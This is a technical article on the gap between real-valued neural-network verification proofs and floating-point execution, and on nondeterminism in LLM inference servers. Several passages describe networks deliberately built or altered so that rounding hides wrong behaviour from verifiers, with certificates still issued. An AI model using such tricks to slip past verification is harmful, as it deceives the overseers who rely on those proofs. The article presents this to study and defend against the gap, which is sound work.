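Even if a team records the version, leaves the model file unchanged and compiles it once, the proof may be about a different function from the one the program computes, because most verifiers treat the arithmetic in the file as exact. This gives the real-valued model, f. The deployed model, r, is the function the program computes when the machine rounds the result of almost every operation.

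The function f is defined on inputs that r cannot receive, such as 1/3, which no binary floating-point format can represent exactly. This is mostly harmless, since a proof about f then covers more inputs than r can receive, but differences between their outputs matter more.

### An increasing function that decreases

SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use as a cheap replacement for smoother curves:

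SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

For positive x this equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), so over the real numbers it always increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, wrote it as one line of C with 32-bit numbers and found two inputs where the larger one gives the smaller output. The first and last rows below are those inputs, and the rows between them are all the 32-bit numbers in between.

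| Input x | 1 + x after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and above 16 they are twice as far apart, so adding 1 to a number just over 15 moves it onto a coarser grid. In the last row the exact sum, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two numbers on that grid, and the rule for ties rounds it up. This makes the divisor slightly too large and the quotient slightly too small. The true function rises by only 0.00000001 between 15 and 15.00000286, much less than the rounding error.

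Every operation here returned the nearest machine number, so the program has no bug in the usual sense. But the property "a larger input never gives a smaller output" is true of f and false of r. The drop is tiny and matters only if something depends on it, such as a check that the output is at least 0.9375, which passes at 15 and fails at 15.00000286.

The number format alone doesn't determine r. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a library of machine-checked floating-point arithmetic for Lean, compares two ways to compute a × x + b, the basic step of every layer. The example takes a = 1 + 2^−9, x = 1 − 2^−9 and b = −1, in a format with 16 significant binary digits. If the machine multiplies, rounds and then adds, the result is 0. Many processors also have an instruction that does both steps and rounds once, which gives −2^−18, the exact answer. The compiler often chooses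 between the two.

### Why a bound on f can miss r

A verifier also rounds its own calculations. Careful verifiers compute with intervals, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the resulting interval is certain to contain the exact value, f(x). Szász and colleagues prove that it need not contain the value that the deployed program returns.

The sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 is exactly 2. From left to right, its partial sums are 2, 2^24 + 2 and 2. The 32-bit format can represent all of them exactly, so the verifier's interval is [2, 2]. A program that adds the first 1 to 2^24 gets 2^24, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. Adding the other 1 also gives 2^24, so the final result is 0. The grouping (1 + 2^24) + (1 − 2^24) gives 1. If the machine may use any order, r at this input is the set {0, 1, 2}, and under Szász and colleagues' definition a property has to hold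 for all three values. The interval [2, 2] is correct for f but contains only one of the three possible outputs.

They prove that this can happen in every standard floating-point format and with every rounding rule, if the environment may add the numbers in any order. More refined methods have the same problem, because on a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic. Adding the numbers in decreasing order doesn't help either, because it doesn't always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that the order with the smallest result is too hard to compute in general.

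If the order is fixed and the verifier uses it, interval arithmetic in the same format does bound r. *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines intervals for this purpose. They are meant to contain the program's result, not necessarily the exact one, so their ends are rounded to the nearest representable number, as in the program. For 2^24 + 1, the interval contains only 16,777,216, which the program returns, and leaves out the exact answer, 16,777,217. The usual interval, rounded outwards, runs from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 and contains both.

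To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues prepared versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, designed to behave normally in some environments and wrongly in others. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 digits. A configuration passed if it reported none of the digits as robust. All ten failed on the network sensitive to number format. Three other networks were sensitive to the order of addition. All ten configurations passed on the easiest of these, four on the next, and none on the hardest.

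These networks were designed to cause problems, so the experiment shows what can happen, not how often it does. The hardest one never misbehaved in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, since users seldom know every order of operations their hardware may use. They attribute the four passes on the middle network to luck, such as an interval that happened to be wide enough.

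In principle f and r can differ completely. Hwang and colleagues consider networks whose activation function returns its input unchanged. In real arithmetic such a network is a chain of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers, so its graph is a straight line or a flat plane. They prove that in floating-point arithmetic, for inputs between −1 and 1, such networks can reproduce any target function exactly, apart from the rounding of the target's own values. The curvature comes entirely from rounding errors, so a verifier that works with real numbers would still treat the graph as a straight line or a flat plane.

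Earlier attacks were narrower. In 2021 Jia and Rinard found violations of proved properties, but according to Szász and colleagues their method works only when the verifier and the deployed program use different precision. In the same year Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's own arithmetic with a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers rely on, so the "proof" was wrong even about f.

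Current tools can still make this second kind of mistake. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, gave four verifiers nine problems from the 2025 competition and turned off the quick searches for counterexamples that normally run before a proof attempt. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of two properties that have counterexamples. PyRAT made the same two errors on a GPU, where it cannot control the direction of rounding. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds outwards, made no errors but settled only one of the nine problems in the five minutes allowed. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers on this benchmark because the quick searches found the counterexamples first.

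### Counterexamples that vanish

Rounding can also produce false alarms. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) converted a small ground-robot network from the competition to plain C, compiled it and ran it on five inputs, each of which a different verifier had returned as a violation of the network's property. None of the inputs violated the property in the compiled program.

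A verifier can report a fault that engineers can't reproduce when the violation is smaller than the rounding error. The verifier finds an input where, by its own calculation, the output is just outside the permitted range, but the program rounds differently and its output is just inside. The verifier may still well be right about the mathematical function f.

It seems to be uncommon for all of a problem's known counterexamples to fail once the problem is converted into C. For their later benchmark, Manino and colleagues converted 208 competition problems with known counterexamples, and in 206 of them at least one counterexample still worked.

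The verification competition has to decide which of these counterexamples count. Until 2026 it allowed a small tolerance on every condition, to be fair to tools whose arithmetic differed slightly from the organisers'. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem. For example, if a network returns the larger of its two inputs, it is true that inputs between 0 and 1 give an output of at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, (1.0001, 0) becomes acceptable, and its output is 1.0001. One tool could then prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and the competition would accept both answers.

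In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly and judged the output by their own reference run of the network. A counterexample counted fully if the output violated the property exactly. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't be used to penalise another tool that had reported a proof.

So in the competition, a verdict of "violated" is a fact about one particular r, while a verdict of "proved" is usually a claim about f. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program is a machine computation and may not agree with real arithmetic. Under these rules, a tool could lose points for a correct proof about f. For example, this could happen if it proved the small network's property, which fails only in 32-bit arithmetic, at (1, −2^24).

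### Outputs that are not numbers

Machine formats include values that are not real numbers. When a result is too large for the format (above about 3.4 × 10^38 for 32 bits), the machine returns infinity. When an operation has no meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, the machine returns NaN ("not a number").

A network can reach NaN from ordinary inputs. Classifiers often turn scores into probabilities by computing e^s for each score s and dividing by the total. If one score is 100, e^100 is too large for a 32-bit float, so the machine divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, even though the correct probability may be very close to 1. Libraries usually prevent this by first subtracting the largest score from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. SoftSign also returns NaN if its input is minus infinity, although its value approaches −1 as the input falls.

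Every size comparison with NaN is false, so if the output y is NaN, "y ≤ 0.5" and "y > 0.5" are both false. A verifier that tries to prove y ≤ 0.5 by searching for inputs where y > 0.5 will therefore miss any input that gives NaN, even though the property fails there. If it finds no other counterexample, it reports the property as proved.

VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't prevent this. Roy and colleagues leave the meaning of comparisons to the number format, so that a query about 32-bit numbers uses the 32-bit rules. The language has no "not", so a user can't ask directly for an input where "y ≤ 0.5" fails. But a query can add a second way to violate the property:

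```
(assert (or (> Y[0] 0.5) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

NaN is the only value that differs from itself, so the second condition catches it. A verifier that interprets the network over the real numbers will treat that condition as impossible, and the condition will have no effect.

NaN also affects programs that use the model. The shop's proof that no customer gets both a refund and a rejection letter still holds, but a customer whose score is NaN gets neither. Over the real numbers, every score is either above 0.5 or at most 0.5, so one could prove that every customer gets an answer, even though this is false for the program.

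The earlier program, which calls the model twice and opens a valve if the results differ, has a similar fault even if the model is perfectly repeatable. The verifier treats the branch that opens the valve as unreachable, but if both calls return NaN, the valve opens because NaN compares as unequal to itself on the machine. To avoid this, a verifier must translate "==" into the machine's comparison, not logical equality.

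Proofs need care even when the proof assistant has an exact model of machine numbers. FloatLib's operation for converting a machine number into the real number it stands for returns 0 for infinity and NaN, because Lean requires every function to return something. The theorem "the real value of y is at most 0.5" is therefore true when y is NaN. To avoid this problem, George and colleagues state in their theorems that the numbers involved are finite, and anyone who uses the theorems has to prove that.

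Interval methods can handle NaN safely by no longer bounding the result. Hwang and colleagues' analysis returns "any value, including NaN" as soon as NaN is possible, so nothing false gets proved. For a ReLU network with finite weights and inputs, ruling out overflow is enough to rule out NaN, because addition and multiplication can produce NaN only after an infinity has appeared.

### Proving a stricter property

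One way to carry a proof from f to r is to prove a stricter bound, as with the quantized network. If r(x) differs from f(x) by at most d for every input in D that the machine can store, then a proof that f(x) ≤ 0.5 − d on D also shows that r(x) ≤ 0.5 for those inputs. For a classifier, two scores can each move by d in opposite directions, so the winning score of f must exceed every other score by more than 2d.

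The bound d comes from a basic fact about rounding. If a 32-bit result is neither too large for the format nor extremely close to zero, rounding changes it by at most one part in 2^24, or about 0.00000006 of its size. A layer adds n products of weights and inputs, and the errors accumulate to at most

((1 + 2^−24)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

plus a minute allowance for results near zero. This bound holds for every order of addition, so it doesn't have the weakness that Szász and colleagues found in intervals. For the sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 it allows an error of about 8, which comfortably covers the possible outputs 0, 1 and 2. It is also much wider than necessary.

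The size of d depends on the numbers inside the network as well as its output. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, two operations in the small network round their results, and d is about 0.00000012. If the second input can be as low as −2^24, the hidden values reach 16 million and d is at least 1, because the output at (1, −2^24) is off by 1.

The contract for the lane-keeping car has to account for d in this way, because the allowances in its proof already use up the full 3 metres. The contract also has to allow for rounding in the program around the network, where the 32-bit conversion (x + 4)/8 can shift a reading by about 0.00000024 metres.

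Properties that compare two calls are harder to repair. Over the reals, SoftSign never decreases, but it rises so slowly near 15 that no stricter version of the property is true. The claim about the program has to be weakened instead. Each output is within d of its exact value, so the program's output never falls by more than 2d as the input grows. For SoftSign, d is also about 0.00000012, which limits the fall to about 0.00000024, twice the largest fall in the table above. Likewise, if a proof shows that two outputs are exactly equal over the reals, the program's outputs are only guaranteed to be within 2d of each other.

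*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) builds error bounds into a fast robustness check. The check uses the margin (the winning score minus a rival score) and a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. In real arithmetic, if the margin at x is greater than L × ε, every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x.

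This reasoning fails for r, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no L exists for it. Murray's argument therefore goes through f. Let x′ be any input within ε of x that the machine can store:

1. The machine's margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′, minus an error E₁.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x, minus L × ε.
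3. The exact margin at x is at least the machine's margin at x, minus an error E₂.

The label is safe if the machine's margin at x is greater than L × ε + E₁ + E₂. For example, with a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, E₁ + E₂ must be less than 0.5. E₁ must bound the error at every x′ in the region, while E₂ only needs to bound it at x.

Murray computes the errors layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives and adds some of its own. Before using the bound for a layer, the check proves that no result in that layer can overflow, so a certificate also rules out infinity and NaN. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that performs the checks is unverified Python code.

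The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust on six 32-bit models. The last column uses an extra run of each model in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. Measurements from this run replace some worst-case estimates, and the certification is still sound.

| Task | Real arithmetic only | With error bounds | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
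| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is small except for the photographs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the photographs, as vectors, are 207 times as large as the changes the model has to tolerate, compared with 35 times for the 62-class characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class character model has the same architecture as the photograph model.

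In 16-bit arithmetic, the error bounds became so large that the method certified nothing. This is a serious limitation because machine-learning accelerators increasingly use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another possibility. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact unless they overflow, and their order doesn't matter.

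### Proving properties of the code

The other approach is to leave f out and prove the property of the program itself. General software verifiers already represent 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, and a C program specifies details that a model file does not, such as the order of additions.

Manino and colleagues built a test set for this purpose, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It has 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and in most cases they know in advance whether it holds. For functions of one input, they found the right answer by trying every 32-bit number. For competition networks, when a property was supposed to hold, they had to trust the verifiers that had worked with real numbers.

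Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average they gave the correct answer for 11 per cent and a wrong answer for 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Most wrong answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo reported false proofs, ten in total.

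Success rates fell quickly as the networks got larger. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the problems on single layers, but 3 per cent of those on control networks from the competition and none on the networks for estimating probability density. These networks have only a few hundred units. Many of the errors came from the mathematical functions in C's standard library, such as exp, because the C standard doesn't specify their exact results and the verifiers have to assume them. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, but some other tools solved fewer problems.

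The benchmark has improved the tools. ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers because of a bug in one of its proof methods, which its developers discovered only after the release of the first version. The next year's version gave no wrong answers. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version solved 231 problems with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

### When a real-valued proof is good enough

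Since software verifiers can't yet handle useful networks, most people who want a proof have to start with f. The evidence suggests that a proof about f is usually a good guide to how r behaves, provided nobody has tampered with the weights.

Murray tested this with an earlier, formally verified certifier that reasons in exact arithmetic. In three image models trained in the normal way, Murray searched for certified test images that had a differently classified image nearby, at the distances people normally use, and found none. Counterexamples existed only for specially constructed images and at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. Rounding errors in these models were tiny, and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

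Murray then altered the weights of the same models to enlarge their rounding errors. The digit model's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of those, the 32-bit program classified a nearby image differently. The number was 204 for clothing and 370 for photographs, the latter being 7.9 per cent of the certified images. The certifier could not detect these failures because its calculation in exact arithmetic had not changed.

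So the source of a model matters. A team that trained its own network, and whose contract has some slack, can reasonably rely on a real-valued proof and estimate d to confirm that the slack is enough. Someone verifying a model file from an untrusted supplier can't rely on such a proof, because the supplier may have hidden bad behaviour in the rounding. Contracts without slack are risky whoever trained the model.

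Another advantage of a proof about f is that it doesn't depend on the machine. If a team deploys one network on three kinds of chip, it can prove the contract for f once, with some margin, and then bound the rounding error separately for each chip. If the team instead proves the contract for the bits of one program, it has to repeat the proof when the compiler changes.

Roy and colleagues considered how a standard should treat verifiers that use real numbers. The first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to specify the arithmetic, so a verifier could use the easier kind without their knowledge. Declaring all verifiers that use real numbers non-compliant would have excluded many existing tools. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore has a "real" type, which a query must use throughout if it uses it at all. By choosing "real", the user explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on real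 numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the program. Declaring the numbers as float32 does not give this permission.

The choice of number type can reverse a query's answer. For the small network's property that fails only in 32-bit arithmetic, the query has no solution with the type "real" but has the solution (1, −2^24) with float32.

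## The same input twice

A program that rounds the same way every time still computes a function, even if that function isn't f, so we can write r(x) for its one output on x in a proof. Many deployed models don't allow this. A shop can send a language model the same refund request twice and get two different answers, even with random sampling switched off and the weights, software and machine unchanged.

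People use the word "determinism" for three separate guarantees:

- Repeatability: the same program, run on the same batch of requests, gives the same results.
- Batch invariance: the result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it.
- History independence: the result for a request doesn't depend on what the server did earlier.

The notation r(x) is valid only if all three properties hold, because x is its only argument. A server can have one and lack another. For example, a server that added the number of requests in the batch to every score would be repeatable, since the same batch would always give the same scores. But a customer can't see the other requests, so their scores for the same input would seem to change at random.

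### Why a busy server changes an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. With sampling switched off, the server adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the reply should be a function of the prompt.

Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) split a sum among many units and add the parts in whatever order the units finish, which is unpredictable. This is the usual explanation for why a language model's replies to the same input vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the explanation is mostly wrong, because a model normally doesn't use those operations when it generates text. When the lab multiplied the same two 2,048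 by 2,048 tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

The lab then used a GPU to multiply a table of 2,048 rows by another table, and again to multiply only the first row by that second table. The two results for the first row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so large products of opposite sign cancelled, which magnifies rounding errors. Each calculation gave the same result every time it was run, so the difference came from the number of rows processed together.

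Servers process requests in batches because a GPU is fastest when it has plenty of parallel work. The number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU divides that work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sum of a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch has only one row, two units share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each unit has enough work to take whole rows and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the row 1, 2^24, 1, −2^24 gives 1 when processed alone and 0 when processed with three other rows. The exact sum is 2.

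Other customers' requests affect the size and shape of the batch, and therefore the order of the additions, but their text never enters the calculation. Because the load on a server keeps changing, a customer who sends the same prompt twice will often have the additions done in a different order the second time.

### From the last digit to a different reply

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, with sampling switched off and each reply 1,000 tokens long. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

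A rounding difference can change the reply only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the probability that models gave each token. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens, the probability of one is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is its lead in score over the other. If rounding raises the lead from 0 to 0.1, the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If it raises the lead from 7 to 7.1, the probability rises by less than 0.0001.

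At most steps in a reply, the scores of the top two tokens are not close, so long stretches of the two replies agree. Once one token differs, the model reads a different text at every later step, and the replies usually drift apart. Longer replies have more chances to diverge.

Some of the differences change what a system does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that ask a model to call an external tool, and in two of them the model made a different call when the shape of the batch changed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a server at three levels of load. One model's text changed on 790 of the problems and its final answer on 33. Its overall accuracy stayed between 93.71 and 94.01 per cent, so the benchmark score showed almost nothing of the changes in individual answers. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measured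 the same weakness in image generators and found no published test of a remedy.

Repeatability can fail too, although less often. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt alone in its batch on a common type of GPU, and one of their set-ups produced two different texts in four runs. The cause was a library's routine for attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. With that routine switched off, all runs agreed to the last bit. In one case the replies split at step 280, where a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens swapped places in the ranking. Those scores are neighbouring numbers in bf16, the 16-bit format that many servers use, so a difference of one rounding step was enough to change the text.

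### One order for every batch

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU operations to divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new operations are slower, because one fixed division of the work can't suit both small and large batches. On a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its normal settings and 55 seconds with the new operations, or 42 after the lab improved the attention code. The two most widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes.

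Even with batch invariance, the scores can depend on the server's history. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, a server stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already handled. It may reuse these results for another request that starts with the same words, or delete them when memory runs short and recompute them later. It may also read a long prompt in several pieces, with sizes that depend on how busy it is. If the division into pieces changes the order of the additions, it can change the scores.

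*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference so that it excludes all of these influences. The definition fixes a configuration W, which consists of the weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that could affect a result. It covers any two runs of the server under W, each starting from any state the server can reach, with any other requests present. If a request in one run has the same prompt and the same initial random sampler state as a request in the other, their outputs must agree as far as both runs go. An output is the complete list of scores, compared bit by bit, together with the chosen token.

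"As far as both go" allows for runs that stop at different times. If one run has produced "Queens, New" and the other "Queens, New York", they agree so far. A third run that has produced "New York City" agrees with neither.

This definition implies repeatability, batch invariance and history independence, but it is weaker than the definition of a pure function. A server that never answers meets it. So does a server that returns zero for every score, as Qin and colleagues point out, because outputs must be equal but need not be correct.

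### What the existing modes achieve

Qin and colleagues measured how close vLLM and SGLang come to this standard on two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. They compared the scores for the same text when they varied the other requests in the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt, whether the server generated a passage or read it as part of the prompt, and whether the server had already stored the beginning of the prompt. The table gives the number of exact matches, with the total number of comparisons at the head of each column. FA3 and Triton are two alternative versions of the attention code.

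| Model | Server and mode | Companions (296) | Pieces (90) | Generated or read (384) | Stored beginning (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | vLLM, default | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama | vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama | SGLang, default | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| Llama | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
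| Llama | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma | vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma | vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma | SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, SGLang's deterministic mode with the Triton code gave matching results in every comparison between batches, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons where the server had generated the text in one run and read it as input in the other. Generating and reading use different numerical algorithms. A customer who continues an old conversation could see this difference if the server has deleted its stored results and must read its own earlier reply as part of the prompt.

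On Gemma, none of the special modes fully passed any column. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the FA3 code uses a length that covers the whole batch to decide whether to apply that limit. One long request can therefore change which code runs for a short one. A team that tested its server only on Llama would have had no reason to expect this. Qin and colleagues don't call the mismatches bugs, because the two servers' developers never promised everything in the definition.

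### A proof in two layers

Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 784 comparisons on both models and on five others. They also proved that it meets their definition, using abstract functions in a way that earlier examples only assumed was legitimate.

The upper layer concerns the engine, the part of the server that groups requests, manages the stored results and starts the GPU operations. For each GPU operation K, the proof introduces an abstract function f_K, the result of K for a single request. Its contract is that when K processes a whole batch, the part of the result that belongs to request r equals f_K(x_r), where x_r is that request's own input. The verifier Verus, which works on programs in the language Rust, then checks an argument by induction over the engine's steps:

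1. At the start the server has stored nothing, so every stored value is trivially correct. "Correct" means equal to the value that the server would get by processing the same tokens from the beginning, alone.
2. Suppose every stored value is correct before a step. When the engine reuses stored values for a request, it first checks that the tokens match exactly. The request therefore gets the same inputs as it would if the server started afresh.
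3. By the contracts, the GPU operations return the same scores and new stored values as a fresh start would. The engine writes the new values where they can't overwrite another request's, so every stored value is still correct after the step.

The scores therefore depend only on W and the request's own text so far. Rounding plays no part in the argument. Because f_K is a function, the engine proof only has to show that the inputs to f_K are equal.

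That would be worthless if K didn't behave as a function of the request's own input. Ordinary GPU operations don't behave this way, but the lower layer proves that Vosti's do. A separate verifier compares two runs of the same operation, for example a matrix multiplication on a batch of M rows and the same multiplication on one of those rows alone. It checks that both runs apply the same arithmetic steps to that row, in the same order and with equal inputs at each step. If so, the results are equal to the last bit, regardless of rounding. The matrix multiplication passes because Vosti chooses how to divide each sum based on the size of the weight table, which never changes, rather than on M.

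Attention is harder, because a run with more text processes extra blocks of tokens that the row in question must ignore. The verifier has to show that these blocks leave the running totals exactly unchanged. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode they sometimes don't, because processing an ignored block can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, which affects later rounding.

Verus accepts the contracts as assumptions and doesn't recheck the proofs behind them, and nobody has proved that a contract means the same thing in both tools. The lower layer verifies the source code of the operations, so the guarantee depends on the compiler and the GPU executing that code correctly. The attention proof also assumes that all its numbers are finite, which Vosti doesn't check at runtime. The proof therefore doesn't cover a request that produces an infinity or NaN.

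The engine has 14,043 lines of code and 64,952 lines of proof, which Verus checks in less than a minute. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both servers' default modes. It runs on a single GPU, which excludes very large models, and it doesn't support models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The guarantee holds only within one W, so a different GPU or a new version of the compiler may give different scores.

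### The objection from cost

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, argue that batch invariance is stricter than anyone needs. In their test, a server handling 10 requests produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh request raised this to 931. If the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch in its deterministic mode, which slowed the other ten requests too and cut the total rate to 415.

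Their alternative relies on the fact that rounding rarely changes a token. The server generates text with its fast operations, then checks it by replaying a few dozen tokens at a time, always in a batch of the same size. Most GPU operations divide their sums the same way for every batch of a given size, so the replay adds numbers in a fixed order and its results don't depend on the load.

Suppose the server has settled one token and guesses the next three. The replay reads all four and computes its own choice for the token after each. If its choices match the first guess but not the second, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the replay's choice, and discards the third. It then overwrites the fast run's stored results with the replay's, because the fast run's results could carry rounding differences into later tokens. Every replay thus starts from and leaves behind a state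 that doesn't depend on the load. Each replay settles at least one token, so the server always makes progress.

The server replays a request only if the customer asked for determinism. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second. More than half of the checked requests never needed a correction. When it checked every request, the server recomputed at most 11 per cent of tokens across the workloads Gond and colleagues tried. The customer gets repeatable tokens but no guarantee about the scores computed in the fast run.

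Zhao and colleagues have another way to keep the fast operations. Their server processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size, 256 in their tests, with dummy requests. It produced 15 to 324 per cent more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The dummy requests waste work when few real requests are active, and with only one active, the method was slower than vLLM's mode when the fixed size exceeded 64.

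The objection that determinism slows inference too much was strong when Gond and colleagues made it in January 2026, but it has weakened since. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast operations are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result mainly because the server uses it to choose which operation to run. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal servers, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also rebuilt LLM-42 on a current version of SGLang. On live traffic it was at least 15 per cent slower than Detent, even when only 2 per cent of requests needed determinism, though it was up to 2.6 per cent faster on one offline job with long documents.

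Detent's guarantee requires users to supply batch-invariant operations, a property Xin and colleagues tested but didn't prove. It also holds only while certain values stay fixed. The best choice of these values depends on the traffic, so an operator may want to change them, which can alter the output text. The fixed values therefore belong in the version v of f(v, x), alongside the weights.

### Two calls in one statement

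Varying outputs are most damaging to two-run properties. Robustness is one when the specification doesn't name the right label in advance. Let c be a refund request and D a set of requests that differ from c only slightly. The shop wants every request in D to get the same label as c, "refund" or "reject":

for every x in D, label(f(x)) = label(f(c))

To state this for a server, let R(x) be the set of all outputs it could return for x, as Szász and colleagues do when the environment can vary. The companions in the batch and the server's history are now part of the environment. The two calls happen at different moments, so any output for x can occur together with any output for c:

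for every x in D, every a in R(x) and every b in R(c), label(a) = label(b)

The request c is itself in D, so the statement has to hold for x = c:

for every a and b in R(c), label(a) = label(b)

The statement now requires only that the server always give c the same label, with no change to the request. For a function, R(c) contains only f(c), so the requirement always holds, because f(c) has the same label as itself. A server that returns 0.51 for c when quiet and 0.49 when busy fails it. Making D smaller doesn't help, because the server fails even when D contains only c.

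No verifier that treats the model as a function can find this counterexample. The "equal-to" clause of VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't help, because two requests to one model file can still be processed in different batches, and a query cannot express that.

One could weaken the statement to require only that each output for x has the same label as *some* output for c. This holds when x = c, but it rules nothing out in the case that matters most, when the outputs for c carry both labels. If R(c) contains both 0.49 and 0.51, any answer to any request in D shares a label with one of them.

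Monotonicity is more demanding than robustness. Suppose the shop requires that a longer-standing customer never gets a lower score than a newer one with the same complaint. If the server can return several scores for the same request, every possible score a for the newer customer and b for the older one must satisfy a ≤ b. If the two customers joined on the same day, their requests are the same and the condition applies in both directions, so a ≤ b and b ≤ a, which means a = b. The server then has to repeat the exact score, not just the label. If the shop allows a tolerance t, so that a ≤ b + t, the condition only requires repeated scores to differ by at most t.

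For a model that gives one answer per request, the margin of 2d described earlier can restore the robustness guarantee even if the server is not deterministic, because the rounding bound d covers every batch. If f's winning score leads by that margin throughout D, a proof that f gives every input in D the same label also applies to the server. This implies that the server gives c the same label every time.

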